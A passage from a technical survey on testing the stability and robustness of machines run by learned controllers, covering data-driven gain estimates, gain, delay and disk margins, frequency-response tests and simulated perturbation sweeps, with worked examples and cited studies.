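A certificate applies to a mathematical model, which may differ from the real machine. In the one-variable example, the model's growth factor is 1.2. If the machine's factor is actually 1.3, the stable region ends at 1/0.3, or about 3.3, instead of 5, and the gain near zero is 2.5 instead of 2. If it is 1.8, the machine is unstable, even though the proof for 1.2 is still correct.

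The standard way to handle an inexact model is to prove the result for a whole family of models. If the growth factor a lies between 1.1 and 1.3, it is enough to check the two extremes with the same storage function V, because V(ax + w) is convex in a, and a convex function is largest at an end of its interval. Zhang and Xu do this for matrices of coefficients. Their certified region for a pendulum of uncertain length shrinks steadily as the uncertainty grows. Junnarkar and colleagues also cover errors that change over time, allowing the motor's strength to deviate by up to 25 per cent, differently at each step. This includes every fixed strength between 75 and 125 per cent of the nominal value, so the certificate also proves the kind of margin that engineers measure by turning up the gain on a real loop.

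The engineer still chooses these families, and a proof cannot show that a family is too narrow. Wang, Weng and Daniel estimated the family from data instead. They ran 100 short simulations of the nonlinear cart and pole, fitted a linear model, and estimated its error by refitting on resampled data. The certified region came close to the one for the true linearised model. The estimated error limits hold only with high probability, so the certificate does too. Other methods skip the model and derive the gain directly from recorded inputs and outputs, which raises the question of how much the recordings cover.

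Smaller gaps can exist between a model and its proof. The pendulum certificates apply to a version of the equations that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds and approximates the motion between them. They also exclude a ball around the upright position, with a radius of about 0.03, because the checker can only confirm strict inequalities and the slack is zero at rest. Matrix inequalities work best close to the equilibrium and could probably cover that ball. The error from the time step is harder to dismiss, so a careful user would bound it and add it to the model as another uncertainty.

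## Estimating gain from recorded inputs and outputs

Every certificate in the previous section starts from a written model of the plant. Without a trustworthy model, a tester can still disturb the running loop and measure the response. Any finite set of runs gives only a lower bound on the gain. More runs can raise this bound, but they cannot rule out a higher gain for some untried input.

### Why random disturbances miss the gain

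Near zero, the one-variable loop follows x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k) and has an energy gain of 2. If w is white noise, a random signal whose value at each step is independent of its other values, each step multiplies the variance of x by 0.25 and adds the variance of w. The variance of x therefore settles at 1/(1 − 0.25) = 4/3 times that of w, and the ratio of the size of x to the size of w is the square root of 4/3, or about 1.15. A longer recording brings the measured ratio closer to 1.15, not to the gain of 2.

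White noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, but this loop strongly amplifies only slow signals:

| Disturbance | Ratio of output to input |
|---|---|
| Sign changes at every step | 0.67 |
| Sine wave, 4 steps per cycle | 0.89 |
| White noise | 1.15 |
| Sine wave, 10 steps per cycle | 1.51 |
| Sine wave, 20 steps per cycle | 1.83 |
| Sine wave, 100 steps per cycle | 1.99 |

The white-noise estimate is 42 per cent too low. A tester who knew that the machine amplifies slow disturbances most would find the gain at once, but a tester of an unknown machine does not have that information.

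### The time-reversal method

For a linear loop, the recordings themselves can guide the tester to the worst input. Koch, Montenbruck and Allgöwer (2019), in *Sampling Strategies for Data-Driven Inference of Input-Output System Properties*, set out the procedure, which works as follows:

1. With the loop at rest, apply a disturbance of size 1 for n steps and record the output. The size of the output is the current estimate of the gain.
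2. Reverse the recorded output in time, so that its last value comes first.
3. Bring the loop back to rest, apply the reversed record as a disturbance and record the new output.
4. Reverse this new output in time.
5. Scale the result to size 1 and start again with it as the disturbance.

Over n steps, a linear loop that starts at rest acts like a matrix G, which turns the list of disturbances w into the list of outputs e = Gw. The largest possible value of ‖e‖²/‖w‖² is the largest eigenvalue of GᵀG. Repeatedly multiplying almost any starting vector by GᵀG turns it towards the eigenvector for this eigenvalue, a standard technique called power iteration. Running the loop multiplies by G. If the loop's response depends only on the time since the disturbance, then reversing the signal in time, running the loop on it and reversing the output multiplies by Gᵀ. The reversals are needed because Gᵀ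 describes a system that responds before its input arrives.

Each round also multiplies every frequency in the disturbance by the square of the loop's gain at that frequency, so the most amplified frequencies gradually take over. In the one-variable example, a long recording that starts from white noise gives these estimates:

| Completed rounds | Estimate of the gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.71 |
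| 2 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 1.95 |

Two extra runs move the estimate about two thirds of the way to 2. A shorter version uses one run per round: it reverses and rescales each output, then feeds it back in as the next input. *Minimax Lower Bounds for H∞-Norm Estimation* (2018) gives both versions for recordings with measurement noise.

The estimate also depends on the length of the recording. In the example, the worst 3-step disturbance reaches a ratio of only 1.47, the worst 10-step disturbance about 1.9, and the worst 50-step disturbance 1.99. *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a version of the estimate for several inputs and outputs to score controllers during their design, and accordingly warns that the result will typically be a lower bound.

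Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *Control-Oriented System Identification* that such iterations also usually converge slowly, need many experiments and can propose inputs that break safety limits. The last problem is inherent, because the method looks for the input that moves the machine most. In the example, the tester has to keep the disturbance's peak below 0.71, or the actuator may reach its limit, making the loop nonlinear.

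For a learned controller, the method therefore works only for small signals around a resting point where the network responds almost linearly. It fails for a walking robot even when the pushes are small, because a push in mid-stride has a different effect from the same push at landing, so reversing the record no longer gives Gᵀ. For such loops, testers instead optimise the disturbance in a simulator.

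A similar iteration can check the plant model behind a certificate. Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, estimate a distance between 0 and 1 that describes how differently two linear plants behave under feedback. Each round applies the same input to the real plant and the model, compares the responses frequency by frequency and shifts the next input towards the frequencies where they differ most. A linear controller that stabilises the model also stabilises the real plant if the controller's margin exceeds this distance. Disturbances enter at the command and the measurement, and the margin is 1 divided by the loop's largest gain from them to the command and the plant's output.

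In the one-variable example this margin is 0.40. The distance between plants with growth factors of 1.2 and 1.3 is 0.09, which is below the margin, so the controller can handle either. The distance reaches 0.40 at a factor of 1.7, exactly where the loop loses stability. Guerrero and colleagues' estimates closely matched the computed values for simulated gas turbines. Their method covers plants with one input and one output.

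### Upper bounds for linear loops

An upper bound on gain must hold even for inputs that nobody tried. Establishing one for a linear system takes very little data, because every run is a sum of scaled, time-shifted pieces of a single recording, provided the recorded input varied enough. *Determining optimal input-output properties* (Koch, Berberich and colleagues, 2020) uses this to test a claimed gain by checking the signs of the eigenvalues of one matrix built from the recording. In its one-variable example, a recording of about 100 steps is enough to find the gain over 50 steps. If the input varied too little, the recording can disprove a claimed bound but not prove one.

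This argument assumes recordings without noise. With noise, many linear systems could have produced the same data. Sivaranjani and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to assume a limit on the noise, find all the systems that fit the data within that limit, and prove a dissipation inequality for all of them. The resulting bound holds for the real system and for runs of any length, as long as the actual noise stays within the assumed limit.

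The method was tested on a simulated mass on a spring, with a slow cosine wave as the input. Its upper bounds on the gain were always above the true value and came close to it when the noise was very small. Increasing the data from 7 to 21 samples barely improved the bounds, because the slow wave produced little new information after the first few steps.

Randomness inside the controller can make the worst-case gain infinite, because the loop can produce output with hardly any disturbance, so the ratio of output to disturbance has no upper limit. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Finite L₂-Gain Stabilization of Stochastic Linear Systems* (2026) studies a setting where the control input is uncertain and the worst-case gain is almost always infinite. The paper replaces the worst case with the probability that the loop meets a chosen gain bound.

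### Upper bounds without linearity

For a nonlinear loop, a recording alone does not constrain the response to any other input. To bound that response, the tester has to assume a Lipschitz constant L for the map from disturbance to output. If the tested disturbance w gave the output e, then any disturbance w′ at a distance d from w gives an output of size at most ‖e‖ + Ld. If every allowed input is close to a tested one, the tested inputs are called a cover, and they bound the gain for all allowed inputs.

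Sharf (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Data-Driven Inference of the L₂-gain*, calculated how many runs this takes. To guarantee an upper bound that exceeds the true gain by at most ε, the number of runs has to grow like

(L/ε)ⁿ

where n is the dimension of the input set, meaning the number of values needed to specify one disturbance. A constant that depends on the input set multiplies this figure. For an accuracy of a tenth of L, the formula gives 100 for a disturbance made of two waves with adjustable strengths. For ten adjustable strengths it gives 10 billion. A disturbance that can take any value at each of 50 steps has dimension 50, which puts a guarantee out of reach.

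Better algorithms cannot avoid this requirement. Suppose every test of a loop gives an output of zero. Another loop with the same Lipschitz constant could also give zero for all the tested inputs, while its output grows at the rate L as the input moves away from them. The two loops' recordings are identical, so any estimate that is safe for the second is too high for the first, unless the tested inputs lie close together. Sharf also proved that estimating the gain with a guarantee takes about as many runs as approximating the entire system to similar accuracy. This result concerns the worst case over all systems with a given Lipschitz constant. Systems with known structure, such as linear systems, can need far fewer runs.

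The assumed Lipschitz constant, L, deserves more suspicion than the number of runs. The Lipschitz constant of a closed loop is its incremental gain, so the tester needs an upper bound on the incremental gain to obtain one on the gain. If the loop stays at rest without a disturbance, L is an upper bound on the gain before any test, and the experiments can only tighten that bound. Estimating L from the steepest slope in the recordings may again give too low a value, because a steeper slope may lie between the samples.

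Choosing inputs carefully can reduce the number of runs. Martin and Allgöwer (2020), in *Iterative data-driven inference of nonlinearity measures via successive graph approximation*, divide the input set into boxes and compute an upper bound for each. They then split the box with the highest bound, run an experiment there and repeat. Their algorithm bounds the gain of the difference between a nonlinear system and a linear model of it, which is the system's ordinary gain when the model is zero. They must exclude very small inputs, because the bound close to zero is at least L regardless of the data.

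The algorithm was tested on a simulated nonlinear system with two state variables, disturbed by two sine waves of adjustable strength. It used 1,000 iterations, whereas an earlier method that fixed all its inputs in advance needed 10,000 samples to prove a bound of 0.48. The guarantee depends on an estimate of L from data, which was 1.04. Even with efficient selection, 1,000 experiments for two adjustable strengths is a lot for a physical machine.

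### Using the known network

Unlike in the worst case of Sharf's result, a tester usually knows the learned controller's weights, and only the plant is unknown. If the plant is roughly linear, a short recording can replace its model in the proofs of the previous section, while quadratic constraints still describe the network.

*Data-Driven Stability and Performance Analysis of Lurye Systems* (Vahedi Noori and Seiler, 2026) uses recorded data to bound the energy gain. The method requires recordings of the linear part under sufficiently varied inputs, and known constraints on the nonlinear part. With noise-free data, the condition computed from the recordings is equivalent to the one computed from a model, and in the paper's example both gave the same gain bound. For a one-variable plant with one input from the nonlinear element and one from the disturbance, the recording must have at least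 five steps. A second version of the method reconstructs the state from the inputs and outputs, so the state doesn't have to be measured.

Zhang, Coulson and Xu, in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, certify stability from one recording of commands and states. The recording needs only as many steps as the system has states and commands combined. A semidefinite program uses it to find a storage function and a region around the resting point from which every run returns to rest. The test is no larger than its model-based counterpart. If the data are noisy, the program must find one storage function that works for every linear plant consistent with the recording.

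The example is a simulated pendulum balanced by a reinforcement-learning policy with two layers of 32 neurons. Three recorded steps of 0.02 seconds each were enough to certify a region of area 1.76. Allowing for noise with a total size of about 0.0007 over the whole recording reduced the area by about a fifth, to 1.42. The simulated pendulum was exactly linear, so the example does not show how a real pendulum's nonlinearity affects the result. The certificate proves that the pendulum returns to rest, but it does not give an estimate of the gain.

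Recordings from normal operation can be useless for this purpose. In the one-variable example without disturbances, the command is always −0.7 times the state, and the state halves at every step. This record could come from a plant that obeys x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), x(k+1) = 1.9x(k) + 2u(k), or x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), where the command has no effect, and no amount of such data distinguishes them. Zhang and colleagues require a recording in which the command is not a fixed multiple of the state, and they acknowledge that closed-loop data may not meet this condition. Adding a small test signal to the command solves the problem.

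Both methods handle a nonlinear network, which the time-reversal method cannot. They still assume a linear plant, so on a real robot they apply only around one operating point, within the range where the plant stays close to linear.

### Fitting a model to a frozen walking policy

A legged robot on rough ground has no such range, and the remaining option is to fit a nonlinear model to many runs. *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (Li, 2026) does this in simulation for walking policies with fixed weights. Li drove each robot with velocity commands from the policy's whole permitted range and recorded about 25,000 short windows of motion for the four-legged Go2. Li then trained a model to predict the response from the robot's current observation and a candidate command. The robot and policy are modeled as one system, so the input that can be varied is a command of only three numbers.

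| Predicted quantity (Go2) | R² on unseen runs |
|---|---|
| Forward displacement | 0.94 |
| Sideways displacement | 0.94 |
| Change of heading | 0.93 |
| Effort of the motors | 0.75 |
| Lowest body height above the ground | 0.88 |

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Li kept the stumbles and slips in the data, which proved essential. A model trained only on high-quality segments had an R² of −1.9 for sideways displacement, far worse than guessing the average. Runs with stumbles and slips matter most for a stability test because a small change in the command is likely to have a large effect in them.

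Unlike the linear methods, the fitted model covers many operating points, and a tester can use it to look for commands with an unusually strong effect. The model gives no upper bound on the gain, because R² measures average error and the gain depends on the worst case. Its typical error in displacement is 1.9 centimetres, so it cannot reliably compare two commands whose results differ by less than that.

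Li found a similar problem when choosing commands to save energy. Li replayed identical starting states with different commands and found that choosing the best command in each state would cut mechanical work by 5.2 per cent. A learned selector saved only 0.55 per cent more than a random mixture of the same commands. Its error in predicting the effect of changing a command was 11.6 per cent, which was larger than the effect it had to detect.

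## Testing the loop with added gain, delay and sine waves

The experiments described so far measure how strongly the loop responds to an added signal, but not how much the loop itself could change before becoming unstable. To find out, a tester inserts a multiplier or a delay into the loop and increases it until the loop becomes unstable. The largest value at which the loop stays stable is a stability margin.

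### Margins of the one-variable example

Suppose that the actuator delivers m times the command. Near zero, where it has force to spare, the example becomes

x(k+1) = (1.2 − 0.7m) x(k)

The state shrinks as long as the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, so m must be between 0.2/0.7 and 2.2/0.7, or about 0.29 and 3.14. Engineers usually express such limits in decibels, as 20 log₁₀(m), which gives −10.9 and +9.9 decibels here.

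With a delay of one step, the command depends on the previous state, so x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7x(k−1). The state now oscillates, but the swings shrink by 16 per cent at every step. With a delay of two steps, they grow by about 6 per cent at every step, so the loop tolerates only one step of delay.

The two changes can also occur together:

| Added delay | Multipliers that keep the loop stable | Is the original controller (m = 1) stable? |
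|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 to 3.14 | Yes |
| 1 step | 0.29 to 1.43 | Yes |
| 2 steps | 0.29 to 0.81 | No |
| 3 steps | 0.29 to 0.53 | No |

The loop stays stable with either a doubled command or a one-step delay, but not with both. With a delay of five steps or more, no multiplier keeps it stable, because the plant's state grows too fast for such late corrections.

### Measuring margins on a learned autopilot

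Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, measured margins this way on a simulated tail-controlled missile flying at Mach 2 to 4. Their network reads the angle of attack, speed and height and sets four gains of a conventional autopilot, which moves the fins. Because linear theory does not readily apply to this combination, they went back to the physical meaning of each margin:

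1. Insert a multiplier m just before the fin actuator and raise it until the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is GM = 20 log₁₀(m) decibels.
2. Remove the multiplier, insert a delay Δt in the same place and raise it until the loop becomes unstable. Read the frequency f of the resulting oscillation. The phase margin is PM = 360 f Δt degrees.

The second formula converts a delay into an angle. A wave with frequency f completes f Δt cycles during the delay, and each cycle is 360 degrees.

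At heights of 6, 8 and 10 kilometres, the autopilot met the usual design criteria of a gain margin above 6 decibels and a phase margin above 45 degrees. A gain margin of 6 decibels means the loop survives a doubling of the command. However, Shin and colleagues looked only for the largest multiplier the loop could tolerate. The airframe is unstable without control, so a large enough loss of fin effectiveness should also make the loop fail, but their procedure does not measure how large that loss is.

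The size of the delay increments can decide whether a controller passes. A linear calculation for the one-variable example gives a phase margin of 56 degrees, reached at a delay of 1.58 steps. A tester who can add only whole steps would see a decaying oscillation with a period of 8.1 steps at a delay of one step, for which the formula gives 44 degrees, just below the 45-degree criterion. At a delay of two steps, the period is 11.6 steps and the formula gives 62 degrees, which passes. The tester therefore needs delays finer than the controller's own time step.

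### Why delay replaces phase for a nonlinear controller

A linear loop responds to a sine wave with a sine wave of the same frequency, so one angle describes how far the output lags behind the input. A neural network can distort the wave, which adds other frequencies, and the lag can change with the wave's size. The margin definitions in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), a comparison of learned controllers, use the frequency response of the open loop. A loop with a nonlinear network has such a response only after a linear approximation replaces the network. Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, also warns that a linear margin cannot be calculated by putting the network directly into the formula.

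A delay needs no such approximation, because a tester can hold back any command or measurement by a few milliseconds and see whether the machine stays stable. Cao and Hovakimyan, in *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller*, therefore define a time-delay margin directly for a nonlinear loop whose controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs. The margin is the longest delay the loop can have without losing stability. For a linear loop, it equals the phase margin divided by the frequency at which a signal returns from one trip around the loop with its size unchanged.

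A phase margin of 45 degrees allows a delay of 125 milliseconds if the loop gain crosses 1 at 1 hertz, but only 12.5 milliseconds if it crosses at 10 hertz. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) notes that a system can have acceptable gain and phase margins and still tolerate very little delay. Some textbooks require only that the delay margin be longer than one sampling step, which is a weak requirement with today's fast sampling. The paper suggests about 10 per cent of the rise time instead, where rise time is the time the output takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the way to a new target.

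Wafi simulated how delay affects a learned policy controlling a slow process, with a time constant of 156 seconds, through a sticking valve. The policy was trained without delay and then held fixed. It worked with delays of up to about 20 seconds and did worse with longer ones. Conventional controllers also deteriorated, and diverged at 300 seconds. On an unstable version of the plant, the policy already tracked worse with a 10-second delay than it had on the stable plant. A Smith predictor, which uses a model to estimate what the output would be without the delay, greatly reduced the deterioration in the cases tested. Wafi cautions that these limits depend on the particular controllers and settings.

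### Estimating margins by repeated trials

Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, estimated margins without a model of the plant. They worked with a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a rod upright. To find the delay margin, they listed candidate delays, reset the pendulum near upright and ran the controller with a delay from the middle of the list. If the loop stayed stable, they tried a longer delay, and otherwise a shorter one. Each round halves the list, so 16 candidates take four rounds. They searched for the gain margin the same way.

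Stability concerns behavior over unlimited time, so a trial of a few seconds needs a pass rule. Turchetta and colleagues ran each trial for five seconds. A trial passed if the arm stayed within 8 degrees and the rod within 4 degrees of their targets throughout the last second. A delay or multiplier counted as tolerated only if five separate runs passed. Longer simulations later showed that some controllers that had passed were not stable.

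The result can depend on the pass rule. Suppose the multiplier in the one-variable example acts on the command before the actuator limit. With m = 4, x never settles at zero because small deviations grow by a factor of 1.6, but the actuator limit keeps x within 0.57 of zero. This loop would pass under a rule that allows deviations of 1 and fail under a rule that allows 0.1.

The margin also depends on the starting state. If the multiplier instead weakens the actuator, the actuator's largest push falls to m. From x = 2, the loop recovers only if m is above 0.4, and from x = 4 only if m is above 0.8. The margin of 0.29 holds only for small starting deviations, so a margin measured near rest can be far too optimistic for a machine that has been pushed far from rest.

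Binary search is also reliable only if a loop that fails at one delay fails at every longer one. This is usually true, but the plant x(k+1) = −0.5x(k) + u(k) with the controller u = 0.7x is stable without delay, unstable with a delay of one step and stable again with two. A search that began at two steps would miss the failure at one.

Turchetta and colleagues used the estimated margins to choose controllers. One search maximised reward alone, while the others looked for the best trade-offs between reward and a margin. They trained five controllers per method in simulation and ran each controller five times on the real pendulum under every condition. The table gives the share of runs in which the rod tilted by more than 20 degrees.

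| Condition on the real pendulum | Reward only | Reward and delay margin | Reward and lower gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Noise on the motor voltage | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Noise on the angle readings | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 grams added to the rod | 100% | 84% | 0% |

The lower gain margin, the smallest multiplier the loop tolerates, was the better guide. Turchetta and colleagues suspect this is because its estimates were less noisy. In a second experiment, they trained on the pendulum itself. With 9 grams added, the reward-only controller failed every time and the one chosen for its gain margin never failed. With 5 grams and both kinds of noise, neither failed, but the controller with the larger margin earned less reward (−0.37 against −0.26). That comparison used only one controller per method. All the controllers in the study were linear and had four adjustable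 numbers, so the results are weaker evidence about large networks.

### Disk margins

Real machines rarely change only in gain or only in delay. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, describe a margin that covers both together. At each frequency, one trip around a linear loop changes the size of a sine wave and shifts its phase. A complex number L records both changes. A perturbation f is another complex number that multiplies L, and the loop reaches the edge of instability when fL = −1 at some frequency. In the balanced version of the disk margin, the allowed perturbations are

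f = (2 + δ) / (2 − δ), with |δ| < α

where δ is any complex number of that size. The set is a disk around f = 1 and contains pure gain changes, pure phase shifts and mixtures of the two. The disk margin is the largest α for which no f in the set destabilises the loop:

α = 1 / (largest value of |S − 1/2| over all frequencies), where S = 1/(1 + L)

For the one-variable example, α is 1.03. This guarantees stability for multipliers from 0.32 to 3.14 alone, or for phase shifts of up to 55 degrees alone, which is nearly the same as the separate gain and phase margins. The guarantee is also close to the actual limit when both change together. At a multiplier of 1.43, it allows a phase shift of 52 degrees, and a one-step delay, which shifts the phase by 53 degrees, destabilises the loop.

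Other loops have a larger gap between their separate and combined margins. Seiler and colleagues give one that tolerates multipliers up to 3.6 and phase shifts up to 29 degrees separately, but becomes unstable when a multiplier of only 1.23 is combined with a shift of 23 degrees. They also constructed a loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees and a tolerance for multipliers from 0.2 to 2.1. It just meets the 45-degree criterion and satisfies the 6-decibel one, yet a small mixed perturbation can destabilise it. Simple hand-designed controllers seldom had enough freedom to combine good classical margins with such fragility. Seiler and colleagues warn that automated design over a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile to combined changes. Reinforcement learning over neural networks is this kind of design, so a designer who rewards a policy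 for its gain and delay margins should also check a mixed perturbation.

The formula also gives the perturbation that first makes the loop fail and the frequency at which this happens. An engineer can build a filter that applies this perturbation and insert it into a detailed nonlinear simulation, which is a more demanding test than a plain multiplier. The margin at each frequency is also useful because models are usually less accurate at high frequencies. In measurements from many hard disk drives, for example, a simple model fitted well at low frequencies and poorly at high ones. A phase margin of 45 degrees may therefore be ample for a slow loop but too small for a fast one. For a machine with several motors, the disk margin can cover changes in all of them at once, while testing one motor at a time can make the system seem more robust than it is.

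### Training a network with a guaranteed disk margin

The formula for α applies to linear loops. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, extend the guarantee to networks by treating δ as an unknown block in the loop whose energy gain is less than α. The block may be nonlinear and change over time. They describe it and the network's units with quadratic constraints, and use a storage function to prove stability for every such block. They leave out biases so that the network cannot move the resting point.

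Their training method alternates between a reinforcement learning step, which changes the weights to increase the reward, and a semidefinite program, which searches for a certificate that the new network has the required margin. If the program finds a certificate, training continues. Otherwise, the algorithm projects the network, replacing its weights with the closest ones it can certify. The original problem of finding these weights and their certificate together is hard, so the algorithm changes variables to make most of it convex, then searches for weights near those from the reinforcement learning step.

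The test system was a simulated cart carrying a flexible one-metre rod. The required α was 0.353, which guarantees a gain margin of 3 decibels and a phase margin of 20 degrees.

| Controller | Guaranteed margin | Approximate reward (maximum 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconstrained networks | None | 3,000 |
| Network with projection | 3 dB and 20° | 2,250 |
| Linear controller with the same guarantee | 3 dB and 20° | 1,500 |

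The guarantee reduced the network's reward by a quarter, but the network still did much better than the linear controller. Junnarkar and colleagues report averages of three training runs. The guaranteed margin is well short of 6 decibels and 45 degrees, which would require an α of about 0.83 and would probably reduce the reward further. The proof uses a simplified model with a rigid rod and no limit on the force, while in the simulation the rod bends and the force is limited to 20 newtons. The proof does not establish that the margin covers these differences.

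### Frequency-response tests and magnetic levitation

In a frequency-response test, the tester adds a sine wave to an input, waits for the loop to settle and records how large the output wave is and how far it lags. Repeating this at many frequencies gives a Bode plot, with one curve for the ratio of output size to input size and one for the lag. The test suits expensive hardware because it does not push the loop to failure, as a margin test does.

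Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann (2025) tested a neural controller on an industrial machine this way in *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System*. The machine floats a plate, called the mover, above a tile of 24 coils and controls its position and rotation in all six degrees of freedom. No fixed magnetic field could hold the mover stably, so the controller has to adjust the currents 4,000 times a second. The network has 250 microseconds to compute each command, and its longest measured computing time was 242 microseconds.

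The network learned by imitating the manufacturer's controller on 4.6 hours of recordings. Training only on normal lift-offs failed to keep the mover in the air, because small errors built up until the network faced situations that weren't in the recordings. Hartmann and colleagues therefore perturbed the target position during recording, so the data included the manufacturer's controller recovering from deviations. The resulting network still settled up to 0.5 millimetres or 0.5 degrees away from its target. A small second network, trained afterwards, adjusts the target to compensate for this error.

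In the first stability test, the target made 100 random jumps of up to 0.8 millimetres or 0.8 degrees in all six directions at once. The average error stayed bounded for all controllers. In the second, the target moved along one axis at a time in a sine wave of 0.5 millimetres or 0.5 degrees, at frequencies from 0.1 to 25.6 hertz, and all controllers remained stable. The Bode plots of the networks resembled those of the manufacturer's controller, which generally lagged less and amplified less, most clearly in rotation about the vertical axis. The corrected network did better in a few frequency bands, such as sideways motion between 10 and 20 hertz. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the networks are slightly less robust overall than the controller they imitated.

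These results show that the network stays stable under moderate disturbances, but not how close it is to instability. For some loops, a Bode plot does show this. If a linear controller acts only on the difference between target and measurement, and the largest size ratio in the plot is M, the loop tolerates every gain multiplier between 1 − 1/M and 1 + 1/M. In the one-variable example, M is 1.4, so the range is 0.29 to 1.71. The lower limit is exact and the upper one is conservative. This rule does not apply to the levitation network, which receives the target and the sensor readings as separate inputs. A delay test would be more informative, especially since the network uses nearly all of its 250 microseconds.

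### Why the amplitude matters

Hartmann and colleagues used a single amplitude for their sine waves. One amplitude is enough for a linear loop, because doubling the input doubles the output. But a network's slope can vary with its input, and a larger wave covers a wider range of inputs, so a result measured at one amplitude may not hold at another.

The one-variable example shows that testing at a single amplitude can mislead. A slow enough wave of size 0.8 exceeds the 0.71 that the actuator can hold off, and x never comes back, although the ratio of 2 measured with small, slow waves predicts that x would move by 1.6. A disturbance of 0.8 that changes sign at every step moves x by only 0.53, so a sweep at 0.8 would fail at low frequencies and look normal at high ones. Small waves can mislead too. The sticking valve in Wafi's simulations moves only once the command has changed by more than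 a threshold, so a weak test signal would get no response.

*Amplitude-Dependent Bode Diagrams via Scaled Relative Graphs* (Krebbekx, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) adds amplitude to the Bode diagram as a third dimension. An earlier method, from *Nonlinear Bandwidth and Bode Diagrams based on Scaled Relative Graphs* (2025), gave one worst-case gain per frequency, whatever the size of the input. The new method limits a quantity that grows with both the strength of the input and how fast it varies. It uses this limit to calculate how large the output can become, and therefore which part of the nonlinearity the output can reach. A smaller reachable part gives a tighter bound on the gain.

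Their example is a simple model of a phase-locked loop, a circuit that synchronises one oscillation with another:

dy/dt = −2y − sin y + u

For small signals, sin y is almost equal to y, so a constant input u makes y settle at u/3 and the gain is 0.33. At an input of about 8, the sine term is negative and helps push y up to 4.5, so the gain rises to 0.56. A tester who measured only small signals would underestimate this gain by 41 per cent. The method of Krebbekx and colleagues bounds the gain for a whole class of repeating inputs, including waves far from a pure sine, but it covers only a linear system with one simple nonlinear element. For a trained network with many inputs, a tester can practically repeat the sweep at several amplitudes instead, from just above the sensor noise to the largest motion the machine can safely make.

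## Measuring lost performance as perturbations grow in simulation

A machine's performance can drop before its control loop reaches a stability margin. In a simulator, a tester can measure this loss directly by increasing the size of a perturbation and recording the functional measure. Simulated crashes do no damage, so the tester can run thousands of trials and continue past the point of failure.

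The standard experiment has five steps:

1. Freeze the controller, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Choose one kind of perturbation, such as noise on the sensor readings or a heavier body.
3. Choose a list of sizes, starting with zero.
4. Run many episodes (separate runs from start to finish) at each size, using the same starting states every time.
5. Plot the average functional measure against the size.

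*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 reinforcement learning algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness, in 220 perturbed settings. Each algorithm trained five policies, and each policy ran 20 episodes per setting. Scores were scaled so that 0 roughly matched a random policy and 100 matched a good reference policy. The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest of four perturbation levels and 5.1 points higher at the harshest, where both groups had lost much of their performance.

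### A sweep of the one-variable example

Suppose the state x starts at zero and a constant force acts on it for 50 steps.

| Force | x after 50 steps | x divided by force | Size of the command (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 0.72 | 74 | 103 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2,195 | 2,744 | 1 |

The cliff in the table is at a force of 5/7, or about 0.714, where the controller reaches its limit. A tester who stopped at 0.6 would measure a gain of exactly 2 in every run and miss the cliff, and adding more runs below 5/7 would not reveal it.

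At a force of 0.6, the controller already uses 84 per cent of its available push. A tester who logs the commands can therefore see the controller approaching its limit, but only if the tester knows which limit matters.

Short episodes can also hide the sharp drop in performance. At a force of 0.72, x is only 1.71 after 20 steps, not far above the 1.44 that a gain of 2 predicts, but it passes 5 at step 34.

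A sweep of a physical parameter also needs a disturbance. If x starts at exactly zero and no force acts, x stays at zero even when the growth factor is 1.8 and the loop is unstable.

### Summary numbers

Testers usually reduce the curve to one of four numbers:

- The drop is the loss of score at a given size, compared with the unperturbed score. Authors often give it as a percentage.
- The breaking point is the smallest size at which the measure falls below a chosen threshold.
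- The area under the curve, divided by the width of the tested range, is the average score over that range.
- The worst case is the lowest score at any tested setting.

Their values depend on the range of the sweep. In the one-variable example, suppose a run succeeds if x stays within 2 of zero for 50 steps, and the tester raises the force in increments of 0.2.

| Forces tested | Area under the success curve | Worst case | Breaking point |
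|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | 100% | 100% | not reached |
| 0 to 1 | 70% | 0% | between 0.6 and 0.8 |
| 0 to 2 | 35% | 0% | between 0.6 and 0.8 |

The same controller scores 100, 70 or 35 per cent depending on the largest perturbation tested. The breaking point doesn't change once the tested range includes it, although the step size limits its precision. A grid test finds only the worst case among the chosen settings, and finding worse ones takes an optimised search.

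A percentage drop also depends on where the score's zero lies. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm pushes an object, and the return (the sum of rewards over an episode) is always negative. It is about −24 for the reference policy and −146 for a random one. If a perturbation lowers the return from −24 to −48, the loss is 100 per cent of the reference return but only about 20 per cent of the gap between the reference and random policies.

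### Raising the perturbation until the machine fails

Another design raises the perturbation during a single run until the machine fails. Pankov (2022), in *Configuration Path Control*, applied it to a simulated two-legged walker, using three kinds of perturbation:

- Torque noise adds a random error to every joint's torque throughout the walk.
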